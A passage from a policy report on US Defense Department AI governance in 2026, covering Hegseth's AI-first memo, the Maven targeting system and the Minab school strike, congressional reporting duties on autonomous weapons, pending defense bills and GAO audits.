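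Even this information has not been available since the office was renamed. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the website names only Stanley and the principal deputy. Pentagon spokespersons would not say who directs the Maven program or provide a current organization chart.

### The January 2026 memo

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth signed three memos on AI, data and innovation, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarizes for defense contractors. The broadest is an AI strategy, issued with a separate classified annex, that orders the department to become an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). It sets up seven projects, each with a single accountable leader. One of them develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain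 execution".

The memo emphasizes speed throughout. DoD must be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The CDAO must measure how quickly projects deploy AI, how much staff use it and what effect it has on missions. The memo does not call for counting errors or civilian harm, although an office could include them under mission effects.

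The under secretary for research and engineering established a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Read literally, this power covers the AI Ethical Principles, the Pathway and even the senior review of autonomous weapons, since all three rest on department policy. The context suggests a narrower purpose, such as waiving network permits and contracting rules, and Directive 3000.09 reserves waivers of the review for the deputy secretary. But the memo contains no such exception. The same under secretary supervises the CDAO and takes part in the first senior review of an autonomous weapon, and is therefore responsible both for removing obstacles and for deciding which of them are safeguards.

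Under a heading on "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", Hegseth redefined the term. Models must be free of ideological "tuning" and of vendors' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. DoD had 180 days, until July 8, to start putting "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The 2022 plan had also called for standard contract language, but that language was meant to help DoD check vendors' products against the principles, and it came with no deadline from the secretary. A contract could include both kinds of clause, and nothing in the memo forbids independent testing.

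In the dispute over its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's new terms because Hegseth's memo binds a company only through a contract. The Pentagon responded to the refusal with coercive measures. DoD's own policies gave Anthropic little support. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons after review, and the ethical principles are policy, so a use could violate them and still be lawful. A vendor that accepts "any lawful use" therefore gives up the right to object on those grounds and leaves compliance with the principles to DoD alone.

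### Whether the principles and the plan still apply

DoD does not seem to have publicly withdrawn the ethical principles or the 2022 plan. Both fairly clearly still apply to weapons, because the 2023 directive requires consistency with them. For other uses of AI, Esper's 2020 memo still appears to be department policy.

Hegseth's memo mentions neither document, but it orders the CDAO to make all existing AI policy guidance fit the new strategy, which could mean small edits or a rewrite. An official could, for instance, read the order as a reason to drop "equitable", although a targeting tool that misidentifies one kind of building more often than another has a technical defect regardless of anyone's view of diversity programs. The Department of Defense's official news story from 2020, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, now carries a notice that it belongs to a historical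 collection and may be outdated. This is weak evidence of a policy change because the notice applies to the web page, not the policy. The Pathway is in a worse position than the principles because it needs offices to carry out its tasks, and no public document shows which ones still do.

DoD argues for a lighter set of policies because the important limits already exist. The law of war applies to a strike whatever software helped to plan it, military justice can punish those who break it, and NSPM-11 makes commanders answerable at every level. Extra policy also slows adoption, which could lead to more deaths if an enemy's forces can find and hit targets faster. This argument has some merit, particularly where a rule only adds another signature.

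The law of war judges commanders by the information reasonably available to them when they decided. If the software presented an old record as current, and the commander had no reason to doubt it, the commander may have broken no law even though the strike killed civilians. Standards for how good that information should be, and whether anyone can check it later, have to come from outside the law of war, and the "reliable" and "traceable" principles are meant to provide them. Not all supporters of rapid adoption think it conflicts with responsible use. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, which criticizes the CDAO's 2025 move as a setback for adoption, calls the choice between speed and responsible use "a false dichotomy".

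### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find and manage targets. It helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the war on Iran, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is about one every 86 seconds, though planners had presumably prepared many of the targets in advance. On the war's first day, February 28, 2026, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children.

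Directive 3000.09 probably did not apply to Maven's part in this. It excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and Maven does not launch anything. A Tomahawk sent to a location a person has chosen is at most a semi-autonomous weapon, which is exempt from the senior review. The directive does not clearly support the argument that the missile and the software form a single weapon system. The ethical principles cover all of DoD's "AI capabilities", so they are the public AI standard that best fits the case.

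No official account of the strike's cause is public. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the administration, summarizes the report, but its headline overstates the role of AI, which was one of several contributing factors. A French summary, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, adds that some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the United States was responsible. President Trump publicly blamed Iran. Newsweek also mentions ignored warnings. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

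Palantir and the officials could both be right, because "overreliance on AI" describes a mistake by people. To find out what happened, investigators would have to distinguish between several possibilities, and each leaves a different trace:

- If the software mistook the school for a military building, they need the image, the version of the software and its output.
- If it correctly retrieved an old entry that described the site as military, they need the date of the entry and the name of whoever last verified it.
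- If staff accepted a suggestion without the usual checks, they need the written procedure and a log of what each person opened, for how long, and who approved the strike.
- If someone raised a warning, they need the message and a record of who read it.
- If planners had chosen the site before the war without Maven's help, they need the history of the target list.

The leaked findings fit the second and third possibilities best. On the narrow reading of "traceable", DoD would have needed to keep only part of this material, mainly the data sources and the software's documentation. It would not have needed to keep a log of what staff saw and did, and without one investigators could not tell a reasonable decision based on bad data from a careless one. It is not publicly known whether Maven kept such a log, and it is unclear whether the system proposed the school as a target.

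Even a supplier may be unable to find out what role its model played in a strike. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time of the strike. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

Questions about AI targeting arose within weeks. A Ukrainian drone developer described the Iran school strike as an example of a familiar danger in semi-autonomous warfare (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). The military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved, but delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. Lawmakers demanded the findings on July 13 (Stewart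 and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but DoD had still not released them by November 26, according to Newsweek. Parts of the file may deserve protection, such as the sources of the intelligence and the details of how Maven works, but it would be much harder to justify withholding the age of the imagery and the checks that staff skipped.

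## What Congress and its auditors have demanded and found

A letter from members of Congress, like the one demanding the findings on the Minab strike in July 2026, does not bind DoD, but a statute does. In three successive defense acts, Congress has ordered the department to report how it changes, applies and waives Directive 3000.09. The reports go to the "congressional defense committees", the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers.

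### Three duties to report on autonomous weapons

The AGORA database has the texts of the three provisions in *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023), *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, and its entry for Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act.

| | Section 251 (fiscal 2024) | Section 1066 (fiscal 2025) | Section 1061 (fiscal 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 30 days after any change to the directive | December 31, 2025, then yearly | 30 days after any waiver |
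| Content | The change and the reasons for it | Lists of lethal autonomous weapons that officials have approved, exempted by waiver, refused or are still reviewing, with dates for approvals and waivers | The reasons for the waiver, a description of the weapon or technology, and how long DoD expects the waiver to last |
| Form | Briefing | Unclassified report | Unclassified written notice |
| Classified annex | Not mentioned | Allowed | Allowed if the secretary finds it necessary |
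| End date | None | December 31, 2029 | None |

Section 251 covers every modification of the directive, however small. If Hegseth has already signed the update that Trump ordered for September 2026, the committees should have heard about it within a month, even if the public has not. But the committees have no right to see a draft, and DoD can meet the requirement with a closed briefing that produces no document.

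Section 1066 requires the most information. Its first report had to cover "all relevant time periods", as the secretary determined them. If Hegseth took that to mean every year since 2012, the committees would have learned whether waivers explained DoD's 2019 statement that no weapon had needed the senior review. But the section does not require reasons, and despite its title, "Reports on approval and deployment", none of the four lists has to include where forces have deployed a weapon. The section also does not cover weapons that a service has judged exempt, although that judgment gets the least scrutiny of any step in the procedure.

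Congress partly closed this last gap in the fiscal 2026 act. Section 1061 adds legal reviews to three of the four lists, according to AGORA. An autonomous weapon that skips the senior review still needs a legal one, so it should arguably now appear on a list while lawyers are examining it, or if they reject it. Once it passes, it no longer appears, because Congress did not change the list of approved weapons. DoD would also have to report any waiver of a legal review, since the amendment covers waivers too. The 2023 directive no longer explicitly forbids such waivers.

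It is unclear whether DoD delivered the first yearly report. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, describe the reporting requirement but don't say whether the department has met it. No part of a report seems to be public, and for at least two months after the due date, officials still did not say whether the United States has such weapons. The second report is due on December 31, 2026.

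The waiver notice requirement in Section 1061 is permanent law and also applies to any directive that replaces the current one. The notice comes after the decision, so a weapon could be in combat for almost a month before the committees learn that its senior review was waived. DoD must state how long it expects a waiver to last but need not report an extension. Basumallik and colleagues recommend requiring an update when a waiver is extended, since each yearly report after the first covers only the period since the last one and might leave out an older waiver still in force.

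The notice is more valuable now that Hegseth's January 2026 memo has empowered the Barrier Removal Board to waive any requirement not set by statute, because the board cannot waive the notice. However, the statute covers waivers "under" Directive 3000.09, and DoD could argue that the board acts under the memo when it sets aside part of the directive, and so needn't give notice. That reading would be strained, but the committees might not find out if DoD adopted it.

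None of the three provisions requires publication, and DoD may still restrict an unclassified notice as controlled information. The committees decide what to release from their own files. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress, but a reporter could use it to request DoD's copy, subject to the usual exemptions. The unclassified form is still useful because a senator can more easily raise a waiver in an open hearing if the basic facts are not secret. DoD could defeat that purpose by moving everything of interest into the annex.

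### Assessing models and planning for advanced AI

The fiscal 2026 act also covers AI outside weapons. Section 1533 orders DoD to form a team, led by the CDAO, to write a standard method for assessing AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the method must cover performance, testing, security and compliance with DoD's ethical principles. This gives the principles some support in statute. Hegseth could rewrite the principles, but the team would still have to assess models against whatever principles DoD has.

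The team has until June 1, 2027, to finish the method, and DoD has until January 1, 2028, to assess its major AI systems with it. Congress set no minimum standard for the systems to meet. It defined a major system as one with at least 500 users a year and excluded those used only for research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users. For instance, a tool that a small planning staff uses to choose targets could fall below the threshold. DoD must brief the defense committees within 30 days of each main milestone, so they should at least know if the work falls behind schedule.

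Section 1535 creates an AI Futures Steering Committee to prepare policy for advanced systems, including artificial general intelligence, or AI that would match people across most mental tasks. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead the committee, which must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and closes at the end of that year. It has no staff or budget of its own and need only meet every three months. DoD had to establish it by April 1, 2026. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a staff briefing on the plans within 60 days. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30 that DoD had established the committee, though the act does not require DoD to announce it.

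### The Senate and House bills for fiscal 2027

These laws mostly require DoD to inform Congress about rules the department writes for itself. The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the fiscal 2027 act, finished on June 10, 2026. The draft would write the review of autonomous weapons into statute, so that a secretary could no longer abolish it by reissuing the directive. The provision largely follows a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the base text, Arms Control Today reported.

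The Coons-Reed bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Coons, 2026), would make it DoD policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable, with continuous and rigorous human oversight. The committee's version keeps the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" but lists what a system needs to meet it. Operators must be able to supervise the system, intervene and take manual control, and they must receive enough data to monitor it. The draft also bars using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. According to *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (Bloomberg Law, 2026), it would also ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States.

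One provision of the committee draft would require systems to keep records of target-selection data and the logic behind a selection, which investigators could use after a bad strike. The provision resembles one in a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, from which the committee borrowed heavily. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (Office of Senator Kelly, 2026) also lists "human operator actions" among the records and requires enough detail for a review after an engagement. Records of operator actions would matter most in a case like Minab, but they may have been dropped from the committee draft, since Arms Control Today's account of it mentions only the data and the logic.

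Recording "logic" is also difficult. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine in *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that it is almost impossible to understand how an AI planning tool reaches a decision. In practice, a program would probably log the inputs, the software version, the output and any confidence score. An investigator could use these to rerun the case, which may be more useful than an explanation generated by the software.

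Second, the draft sets up a central repository of incidents, including failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The near misses may be the most valuable entries. If software proposes a school as a target and an analyst catches the mistake, nobody is hurt and no outside body investigates, but the next unit to use the software needs to know about it. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of the bill lists the repository but doesn't mention public access.

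Writing the review into law might leave a large gap. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the draft does not directly address the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still grant one. They also suggest that Congress let any detailed rules expire after a year or two so that it has to revisit them. Tsotniashvili, one of the experts Small Wars Journal (2026) consulted, called codification necessary but insufficient and wanted specifics that would make oversight "meaningful rather than ceremonial". The record-keeping rule could do this if somebody outside the program reads the records.

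The House bill leaves the rules to DoD but specifies which systems they must cover. It would have the department revise Directive 3000.09, or write separate guidelines, for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". That includes software for developing targets and matching weapons to them, so the new policy would plainly cover a system like Maven, which the current directive probably does not. Clark called it a "big change". DoD would have a year from enactment to do this, and the policy would need procedures for identifying which commanders or operators authorized, supervised and ended a use of force. MeriTalk reports that the House bill also has its own incident program for AI failures and security vulnerabilities.

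The best law for accountability would combine the House's explicit coverage of planning software with the Senate's duty to keep records. Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum", but he doubted that Congress would loosen restrictions promptly as the technology improved. His doubt is a good reason to keep technical limits out of the statute, but a weaker objection to requiring records, since investigators will need them however good the software becomes.

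### A stalled bill and a smaller testing office

The war on Iran, not the AI provisions, has held up the bill. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version on July 14 (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). Eight days later the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). House Republicans also arranged to attach a contested voter-identification measure before sending the bill to the Senate, where Republican leaders had said they lacked the votes for the measure. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, had supported the bill in committee, but on the day of the floor vote he argued that supporting it now meant supporting the war.

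Senators withdrew the motion to take up their version of the defense act, S. 4784, on July 23 (BillTrack50, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary from November, still refers to the act by that number, and the bill does not seem to have become law by early December. S. 4784 would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to the contents list in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). The Pentagon's November 30 memo on the planned Autonomous Warfare Command still allowed for the possibility that no such legislation would pass. Congress has passed a defense act every year for more than six decades, so a late compromise is likely, but the AI sections may not survive it.

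In the meantime, members have relied on letters. In a June 12 letter about the directive's 90-day rewrite, Senator Gallego asked six questions, some of which went beyond weapons (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He asked how DoD will prevent friendly fire caused by the recommendations of targeting software, and whether its staff for preventing civilian harm also deal with such software. He also requested any DoD assessment of the risk that adversaries might deliberately provoke accidents. It is unclear whether Hegseth replied, and he could have done so privately.

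Thorough testing depends on money as well as rules. Congress created the office of DoD's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check independently whether weapons work under combat conditions. Under the Senate's plan, the office would have to ensure that autonomous systems function as expected against an enemy who adapts to them. The administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today. If Congress accepts the cut, the officials who conduct senior reviews will probably have to rely more on tests run by the same service that wants the weapon. The fiscal 2026 act protects one small part of this work by barring DoD from eliminating certain teams that simulate cyberattacks during operational tests unless it first sends Congress a certification.

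### What the auditors found

GAO can examine DoD's records and interview its staff, which makes it the strongest regular check from outside the department. It cannot order changes, but it publishes recommendations and tracks what happens to them. GAO's first broad audit of military AI, *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), originated in a House committee report and covered strategy, the inventory of AI projects, and cooperation among DoD's organizations. The auditors reviewed laws and plans, interviewed officials, and surveyed the whole department.

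The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that DoD's nine AI strategies and plans did not fully describe the resources needed or the risks of adopting AI. DoD's inventory of AI activities left out classified ones, and DoD had no overall plan for completing it. Officials said later phases would fix the gaps. DoD accepted all seven recommendations, and by August 2026 GAO had closed six as implemented.

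| GAO's recommendation | What DoD did | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Make future AI strategies comprehensive and consider GAO's accountability framework | Issued a strategy in November 2023 that includes the framework's four principles | Closed |
| Set procedures for reviewing the strategy | Issued guidance in 2024 that calls for a yearly review | Closed |
| Write a roadmap for the AI inventory and budget data | Sent OMB a roadmap in response to a separate request | Closed |
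| Define outcomes and performance indicators | Set goals in 2023 and a process for indicators in 2024 | Closed |
| Write a roadmap for the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for developing AI | Gave GAO a roadmap, then dropped the platform and adopted alternatives | Closed |
| Establish common AI terminology | Issued a lexicon in September 2023 | Closed |
| Define who is responsible for what when DoD organizations collaborate on AI | Issued a charter for the CDAO in November 2024 and is revising it; has not issued the directive meant to follow | Open; DoD expects to finish by April 2027 |

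GAO has closed six of its seven recommendations, mostly because DoD produced documents. It closed the inventory recommendation because DoD had produced a roadmap, and did not say in its status note whether the inventory now includes classified projects. Those projects probably include many of the uses that matter most in combat, so Congress may still lack a full list of what the military does with AI. GAO based several of the other closures on the 2023 strategy, but since January 2026 the CDAO has been under orders to align all AI policy guidance with Hegseth's newer strategy.

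The open recommendation may be the most important for accountability. In 2022 GAO recommended that DoD define which organizations lead and who takes part in decisions about AI. If DoD meets its current estimate, it will have taken five years to document these roles. The delay is partly due to the CDAO's move in August 2025, which required DoD to revise a charter that was then nine months old.

In 2023, two narrower GAO reports found that DoD had no department-wide guidance for buying AI and had not defined or identified its AI workforce. The second gap makes it hard to judge whether the department has enough people who can test the AI it buys.

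GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) also examined buying, through 13 purchases at DoD and three civilian agencies. Some officials told the auditors that they had trouble getting technical experts to evaluate contractors' proposals, and that the costs of AI were hard to understand. None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases, such as which contract terms on testing or data rights had worked. GAO recommended that each agency require its staff to collect these lessons and share them through a common repository. DoD agreed, and the recommendation to DoD remains open. Lessons about testing terms are especially relevant now that Hegseth has ordered "any lawful use" clauses into DoD's AI contracts, because a vendor can give up its say over how a model is used without granting the government the right to inspect it.

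None of these audits examined whether a particular weapon or targeting system met DoD's rules. As far as is publicly known, neither GAO nor the DoD inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, has published an audit of the senior reviews. An auditor with the right clearances could check how services decide that a weapon is exempt, whether the written records exist, and whether the waiver notices sent to Congress match the waivers in DoD's files. Secrecy need not prevent such an audit, since GAO issued its 2022 audit as a restricted report in February and released a public version in March without the details that DoD considered sensitive.
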